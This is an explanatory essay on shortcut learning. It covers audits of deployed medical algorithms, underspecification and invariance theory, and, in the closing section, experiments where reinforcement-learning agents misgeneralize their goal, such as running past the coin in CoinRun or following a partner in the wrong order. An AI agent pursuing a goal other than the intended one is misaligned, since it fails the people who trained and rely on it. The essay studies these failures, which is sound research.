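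## Audits of systems in use

A model is deployed once people use its output to make decisions about real cases. Before that, developers may test it only on stored records, and a hospital may then run it silently, scoring current patients without showing anyone the scores. Later, staff may see the scores but remain free to ignore them, or a high score may trigger an action by itself. A faulty model can directly harm people only at these last two stages.

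Most of the best-known cases of shortcut learning did not affect decisions on a large scale. The Pittsburgh team decided not to use its pneumonia network on patients. The X-ray networks that learned to recognise hospitals were research models, and few if any doctors relied on the COVID-19 detectors. Amazon's résumé screener may have had more influence, but the only evidence is Dastin's report and the company's statement. Two American medical systems did affect decisions on a large scale, and researchers obtained the records they needed to audit both.

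### Choosing patients by cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one such algorithm at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The Washington Post's *Racial bias in a medical algorithm favors white patients over sicker black patients* (2019) identified the seller as Optum, a health services company. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. Slides on the study, SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, give a figure of 70 million for the audited software alone.

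The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Around the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. These measurements are a useful check on the count of diagnoses, which depends partly on who gets to see a doctor.

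An audit that checked only costs would have found no problem with the algorithm. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so patients with equal scores had roughly equal costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that other barriers to care, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors may contribute. Cost was therefore a flawed proxy label for illness, and leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias.

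### How much would a better label change?

The most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above that threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill.

No real algorithm could be expected to reach 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which nobody could know in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a sick White patient whom the algorithm had not selected was never added.

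In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained three models to predict different labels from the same kinds of input, again without race. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
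|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group also accounted for about a quarter less spending, which matters because the programme is meant partly to save money. Choosing a label therefore means partly deciding what the programme is for. The audit relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

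Doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83), though they still credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company then repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Companies rarely confirm faults in their own products this way, and the national data largely remove the concern that one hospital might be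 unusual. The paper describes a plan to include such changes in a later version but doesn't establish that hospitals ever received one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic Systems included a warning system in its electronic health record software. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

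In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Jercich reported an AUC of 0.63 in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

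Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, without the tuning a hospital would do before use, and a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases.

The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so they are the people an early warning could help. But the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 38 for each of the 183 patients.

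Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but it had also labeled sepsis differently from the evaluation that found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Some of the gap may therefore come from the definition of sepsis and not from the move to a new hospital.

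Epic's sepsis model also performed worse on average in tests elsewhere than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The same meta-analysis found a smaller gap for Epic's readmission model, with a combined AUC of 0.70 against the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

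### When a model follows the doctor's suspicion

An AUC of 0.63 is poor, and even that may overstate how much the model added to what doctors already suspected. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of them and in 95 of the other 950, and they order blood cultures for all 135. A model that raised its score only when a doctor ordered a culture would have an AUC of 0.85, but it would give doctors no new information and would miss all ten sepsis patients they had not suspected.

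A hypothetical sepsis model that relied only on blood culture orders would pass external validation, because doctors in most hospitals order cultures when they suspect sepsis. To detect the problem, researchers have to look at when the predictions were made. If they count only those made before the order, the model gives every patient the same score and its AUC falls to 0.5.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predicted sepsis before doctors began to act, using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps doctors judge the severity of an infection) as a sign that doctors had begun to act. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team also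 built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. The table gives the AUCs.

| Predictions counted | Epic's model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The 0.87 for Epic's sepsis model includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is of no use to a doctor. Before doctors had begun to act, the model did no better than guessing. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), some of the data that make such a model accurate may enter the records too late to help. The first version used antibiotics as an input, which gave it an obvious way to follow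 doctors' decisions.

Copying orders probably accounts for only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The baseline model had no orders to copy, but its AUC also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's. Early predictions are harder for any model because it has less information and the patient may not be very ill yet.

The scoring method may also have exaggerated the fall. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while many other patients were scored for days and so had more chances of a high score. This could push the AUC of a useless model below 0.5. The extra 0.06 that Epic's model lost is a better, though rough, indication of how much it relied on doctors' actions.

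In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published on its positive effect on patients. Epic's claim is compatible with Michigan's results, because a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture learns nothing new about the diagnosis from a later alert, but the alert might still get antibiotics to the patient sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite one study that looked for this effect and found no improvement.

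### The second version

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

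When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new model's AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the model does not depend mainly on those orders. It could still be using subtler signs of a doctor's concern, such as other tests.

The label also depends on what doctors do. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the alert would count as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case, which would inflate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the old model had already been sending alerts and the rate of recorded sepsis did not change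 after the new model arrived.

Doctors would often start treatment before the recorded onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before onset under the same definition. A prediction made two hours before the recorded onset may therefore count as early in a study even if it comes after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

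False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, according to the company. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan validation.

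### What makers of medical devices publish

The Michigan researchers could audit Epic's model because their hospital ran it. For most medical AI, outsiders have to start with what the maker or regulator has published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts summaries of the devices it authorises, and several reviews have tallied the information in the summaries for AI devices.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographics for the study patients, and 91.3% had no reported assessment of bias. The reported assessments mostly concerned sex and age. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes an earlier review of 692 devices, which found no demographic data for 77.9% of them and race or ethnicity in only 3.6% of the summaries. The figures may differ because the reviews covered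 different devices or counted different things as demographic data.

More recent summaries are somewhat fuller. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* found that 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of ill and healthy patients, respectively, that a device classifies correctly.

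A summary can include the number of Black patients who took part without giving the device's accuracy for them. For devices authorised in 2024, 15.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of public summaries that would let a reader check for a shortcut tied to race. To look for the shortcuts found in X-ray models, a reader would need results broken down by scanner, hospital or presence of a chest drain, which the reviews' percentages don't cover. The FDA may have seen more than it published, since the summaries don't always include everything a company submitted, but independent researchers can't use data that only the regulator has.

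Evidence from patient care is even scarcer. A 2026 census of devices authorised up to December 2025 gives its main finding in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The researchers used automated searches to find outcome studies, so they may have missed a few. An outcome study can show whether patients do better when doctors use the device, though it might miss a shortcut.

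### Why documented cases are few

An auditor needs the model's inputs and scores for real people, and a record of what happened to those people that doesn't share the model's fault. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of this data for a commercial algorithm, and they describe their access to it as a rare opportunity. Without it, researchers can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause, as with the hiring software in the Workday lawsuit.

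Companies hold most of the information about how deployed models perform and have little reason to publish bad results. In their 2021 study, Wong and colleagues at Michigan complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Hospitals could test the models they buy, but the researchers say that many adopt sepsis tools without doing so.

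A hospital that checks its models for faults may still miss one like the cost algorithm's, which routine figures would not have revealed. Staff who receive useless alerts may simply learn to ignore them, and a hospital that quietly switches off a disappointing model does not publish the case.

The number of known cases is weak evidence of how common shortcuts are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 deployed systems (30%) rely on a harmful shortcut. Auditors get access to 20, mostly ones that somebody already suspected, and find a shortcut in 12. Dividing the known cases by the number of deployed systems would give a rate of 1.2%, while dividing them by the number of audited systems would give 60%.

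Published audits can also make shortcut learning look more common than it is, since an audit that finds nothing wrong attracts less attention than one that finds a problem. To estimate how common it is, auditors would need to choose systems at random, regardless of complaints, and get the same access to each.

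## What training data fails to rule out

Theory can explain which datasets allow models to learn shortcuts and why models so often learn them during training. It can't show how many deployed models rely on shortcuts, and too few audits have been published to show this either.

If all 500 cows in the invented photographs stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, a background rule and a shape rule would both fit every photograph, so the data could not rule out either. The original collection has 50 photographs that contradict the background rule, yet a model may learn it anyway. Since that collection does contain evidence against the rule, the explanation has to come from how training works.

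### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested for this by training the same network repeatedly on the same data. In most experiments the runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets chance details of training such as the starting weights. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour the held-out test doesn't cover.

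In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary held-out pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated pictures followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

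The results on pixelated pictures show that the copies learned different rules, but not which cues they used. An experiment with the language model BERT tested one possible cue, the gender of a pronoun. The team trained five copies of BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences that mention one person by profession and another person, with wording that settles which of them the pronoun refers to. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed each model's answers for each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models.

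These correlations measure how closely a model's answers followed the employment figures, but not how large the changes were. Still, accuracy was almost unrelated to these correlations (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model did not need a strong stereotype to do well. If a developer had kept the most accurate of the 100 models, the strength of its stereotype would have been more or less random.

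### A cue that supplies 90% of the prediction

Perfect agreement between cue and intended feature is the extreme case of underspecification, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs. The core feature is z, the cue is always 3z, and the right answer is z. The model gives the core feature a weight w₁ and the cue a weight w₂, so its prediction is

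w₁ × z + w₂ × 3z

The model is right on every training example whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, where w₁ is the weight on the core feature and w₂ is the weight on the cue. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 uses only the core feature, and setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/3 uses only the cue. Infinitely many other pairs also satisfy the equation.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a pair of weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here each step changes the cue's weight three times as much as the core feature's, because the cue's values are three times as large. If both weights start at zero, training therefore ends at 0.1 for the core feature and 0.3 for the cue. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.1, compared with 1 for the solution that uses only the core feature.

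With these weights, the core feature contributes 0.1z and the cue contributes 0.9z, or 90% of the prediction. If the cue flips to −3z in use, the prediction becomes 0.1z − 0.9z = −0.8z, which has the wrong sign. Other starting weights lead to other solutions:

| Starting weights (core, cue) | Final weights | Prediction in training | Prediction if the cue flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | z | −0.8z |
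| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 | z | −0.2z |
| −0.3, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.4 | z | −1.4z |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | z | z |

All four models have zero error on the training examples and on any held-out examples from the same source. The weights that training reaches also depend on the cue's units. If someone recorded the cue as z/3 instead of 3z, training from zero would end at weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and the cue would supply only 10% of the prediction.

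D'Amour and colleagues prove a related result for a simple kind of network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Two such networks can have the same held-out error, but a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other. Ordinary use would rarely produce exactly that shift, so the proof doesn't establish how often the difference matters.

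### Why a model may ignore counterexamples

Even when the data contain counterexamples, using the cue may make a model more accurate. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use the ink, even though some marked lesions were harmless. The model wouldn't have that information if it had to judge a lesion before a doctor had marked it.

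A model can learn a spurious cue even when the intended rule would score higher. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and sometimes never learn the complicated ones. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that this happens in one precisely defined case. The intended rule is XOR ("exclusive or"), which works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp is on if exactly one switch is up. One switch alone gives no information about the lamp, so a model has to combine the two. A third input, the cue, matches the answer in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random noise. If λ is 0.1, the cue alone is right 90% of the time, while the XOR rule is always right.

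The network has two layers and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. At the start, the change in an input's weight depends mainly on how well that input alone predicts the answer. The cue's correlation with the answer is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 in this example, while each switch's correlation is zero. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but they start behind by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs.

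The network soon uses the cue to answer most examples correctly and confidently, so these examples contribute little to further training and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. By the theorem, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. Without the cue, the amount of training that produces this result would have been enough, up to minor factors, to learn XOR.

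The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The share of counterexamples must shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. Their absolute number can still be large, because the batches are very large.
- The starting weights and the training steps must be small, and the number of neurons must stay within certain limits.
- Every batch consists of new examples, all the inputs take only two values, and there is just one cue and one intended rule.

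The theorem also describes the network after a particular amount of training, so it doesn't rule out recovery with more training. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the network can recover if counterexamples are common enough. With 100 inputs and a large enough fixed λ, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the cue, and the network classified both kinds of example correctly.

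In the paper's simplified calculation for a single neuron, the cue's weight grows until the network's confidence matches the cue's true reliability, and the XOR weight then slowly catches up. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, catching up takes nearly five times as long with 1% counterexamples as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. A team that stops training when the average score levels off could easily stop too early.

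Batch size may matter as well. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour before the digit. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour. The paper's theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the intended feature, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. These results needn't contradict the XOR theorem, which assumes batches so large that they remove most of the noise.

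### More data of the same kind

More data and longer training could both help with the original cow photographs, because the new photographs would include more cows on sand, but neither can help if every new cow stands on grass. If two rules agree on every photograph the source can produce, they will make the same errors in training and in the held-out test, however many photographs are used. An agent's training can likewise fit two different goals equally well.

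Training data can rule out reliance on the cue if the cue varies while the core feature stays the same. In the linear example, one new case is enough. If the core feature is 1, the cue is −3 and the answer is still 1, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the cue. Real networks need more counterexamples because they are more flexible and their data are noisier, but on Waterbirds just 240 pictures made a large difference.

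If the cue never varies naturally, someone can set it regardless of the answer. Pfungst did this by hiding the questioner from the horse, and a photographer could do it by leading cows onto a beach.

The third option is to bring in knowledge from outside the data. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, in which an infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. If cases grow by about 10% a day, β could be 0.3 with 5 infectious days, or 0.15 with 20. But at the peak, about 6% of the population would be infected at once under the first pair of values and about 30% under the second. More case counts from the same early weeks could not distinguish the two pairs, but doctors could do so by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

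Applying outside knowledge doesn't have to lower a model's held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues also studied networks that predicted kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The networks varied in how much they relied on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test. But removing the ink from the skin photographs would probably lower the score, because the ink contains information that the rest of the picture lacks.

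### Invariance as an assumption

Developers often can't identify the cue they should remove. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) doesn't require them to. It uses training data from several known environments, such as countries or hospitals, and assumes that the right features predict the answer in the same way in every environment, while the link between a spurious cue and the answer varies.

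For example, suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from another, camels stand on sand equally often, and the two animals are equally common. An animal on grass then has an 80% chance of being a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second, while an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in both. Developers normally shuffle all their pictures together, which discards this difference between the countries.

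IRM divides the model into two parts. Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. R^e is the model's average error in environment e. The method looks for

the Φ and w that minimise Σ R^e(w ∘ Φ), where w is also the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment separately

Without the second condition, this would be ordinary training on the pooled data. With it, Φ can't include the grass, because the best use of grass differs between the two countries. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that grows if scaling the model's output up or down would reduce the error in any environment.

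Their example has an outcome Y and two inputs. X₁ helps cause Y, and X₂ is a later copy of Y with a little noise added. X₁ and the other influences on Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best weights in each environment.

| Inputs used | Best weights, variance 10 | Best weights, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
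| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the model that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mainly on X₂, because X₂ is nearly a copy of the answer, and its error would grow without limit as disturbances to X₂ grew.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can't rule out a cue that is equally reliable in all the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset don't count as different environments. Seventy-eight hospitals might not count either if all of them send asthmatics to intensive care, because asthma would then predict survival about equally well in each. IRM also can't correct a flawed label if the flaw is the same in every environment.

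### Proofs that invariance can fail

Even when the cues do vary, there may be too few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that their method works for linear models if the environments are diverse enough and number at least

d − r + d/r

Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations of them that Φ keeps. A model with 100 inputs that keeps 10 combinations would need 100 environments. The researchers call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models, which include nearly all image classifiers.

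Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data in which some features have the same relationship with the answer in every environment. Other features, which they call environmental, have a relationship that varies. They found that a linear model trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses only the features with a fixed relationship if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it also relies on the environmental features.

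A feature can be stable across every training environment and still fail in a new one. Suppose two cues each point towards the right answer in training, but their strength varies between environments. In the first environment, cue A has strength 1 and cue B has strength 2. In the second, the strengths are reversed. Neither cue is stable, but their sum is 3 in both environments, so it passes as an invariant feature. In a new environment where both cues have strength −1, the sum points towards the wrong answer. A third training environment in which both had strength 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would have been 4. Photographs have many possible cues, including the background, the lighting and the camera, so a handful of hospitals or countries could easily be too few to rule out such combinations.

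Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can use only environmental features and still have a lower training error than the best model that ignores them. More examples from the same environments wouldn't change this, because the proofs already assume unlimited data from each environment.

The result for nonlinear models is worse. There is always a model that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the right model in the training environments. In an environment that differs enough from these, on nearly every example it gives the same answer as a model trained the ordinary way. If the cues reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a model, or how well invariance methods perform on real datasets.

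*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM prefers one invariant model over another that does better in new environments. It also notes that chance differences in a finite sample can make a truly invariant model appear to vary. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) discusses a later method that works without labels for each example's environment but still requires assumptions about how the environments are related. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) states that invariant learning methods "universally rely on assuming certain invariance properties".

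### Do large and varied datasets solve the problem?

The mathematics shows that varied data can rule out a shortcut and that common counterexamples help training overcome simplicity bias. This partly supports the many practitioners who would say they don't need any of this theory. They would argue that a large enough collection of photographs will include cows on beaches, in barns and on snow, so the background will stop being a reliable cue.

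D'Amour and colleagues provide some evidence on the question by comparing ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger image model first trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. They finished BiT's training on ImageNet 30 times, using different seeds. The table gives the average accuracy on heavily altered pictures, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
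|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on every kind of altered picture. Its gain of 36 points on pixelated pictures is far larger than the differences between copies, so a developer would benefit much more from the larger model and dataset than from a lucky seed. But underspecification remained, as BiT's copies varied more than ResNet-50's on pictures with changed contrast, even though they all started from the same pre-trained network. Copies from separate pre-training runs might have varied even more.

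This evidence dates from 2020, and developers have since trained models on much larger datasets. But Li and colleagues write that scaling up "has not solved the problem", citing work on large language models that exploit shortcuts in particular datasets. A larger dataset from the internet would probably help with recognizing cows, since people photograph them in many places. It would help less with pneumonia, because a million more records from hospitals that treat asthmatics in intensive care would still not show how asthmatics fare at home.

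The size of a dataset therefore matters less than whether the cue and the answer appear without each other often enough. A team can count how often this happens for a cue it has thought of. For other cues, it can train several copies of the model with different random seeds and see where their predictions differ. But the copies may all have learned the same shortcut. Stress tests are also limited, since in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a model's performance on one was usually a poor predictor of its performance on another.

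## Experiments with agents that learn the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on the background labels a camel on grass as a cow, but that error affects only one label. An agent, such as a model that controls a game character, chooses one action after another, so a wrong rule can affect everything it does.

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are models that choose actions. The agent tries out actions in an environment, and a program gives it a number, the reward, when something desirable happens. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Unlike a label, which gives the right answer for each example, a reward may come only after hundreds of actions and doesn't indicate which of them led to it.

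*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for reinforcement learning agents that earn little reward in a new setting because they still act capably but appear to be maximising a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers any learned model, even one trained without rewards, that can achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behaves in a way that fits another goal instead. The model need not contain any representation of that other goal.

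### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or after 1,000 steps.

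Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right end of the level. The agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

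An agent can also fail in a new setting by losing its skills, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability failure. They give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails when the image contrast changes.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Many coins lie on the way to the right-hand wall, and a program that picked at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's lead of less than four percentage points could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

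The coin may still have had a small effect on the original agent. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated it would have if the coin had been invisible.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin at a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and doing it in more levels helped more. The wrong goal persisted longer in another game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

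### Useless keys and a misleading partner

In a second game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but earns a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, the ratio was reversed. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

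Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it could earn the reward by following a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, finding its way around the obstacles but incurring repeated penalties. It could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to change course.

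### The steps of the argument

Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization can both arise when two different rules fit the training. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every original CoinRun level, just as background and shape give the same answer when every cow stands on grass. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this condition. Two goals are ambiguous in training if they have exactly the same best policies in every training situation. Suppose there is also a new situation where every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one. The paper proves that if training may produce any capable agent that does best in the training situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

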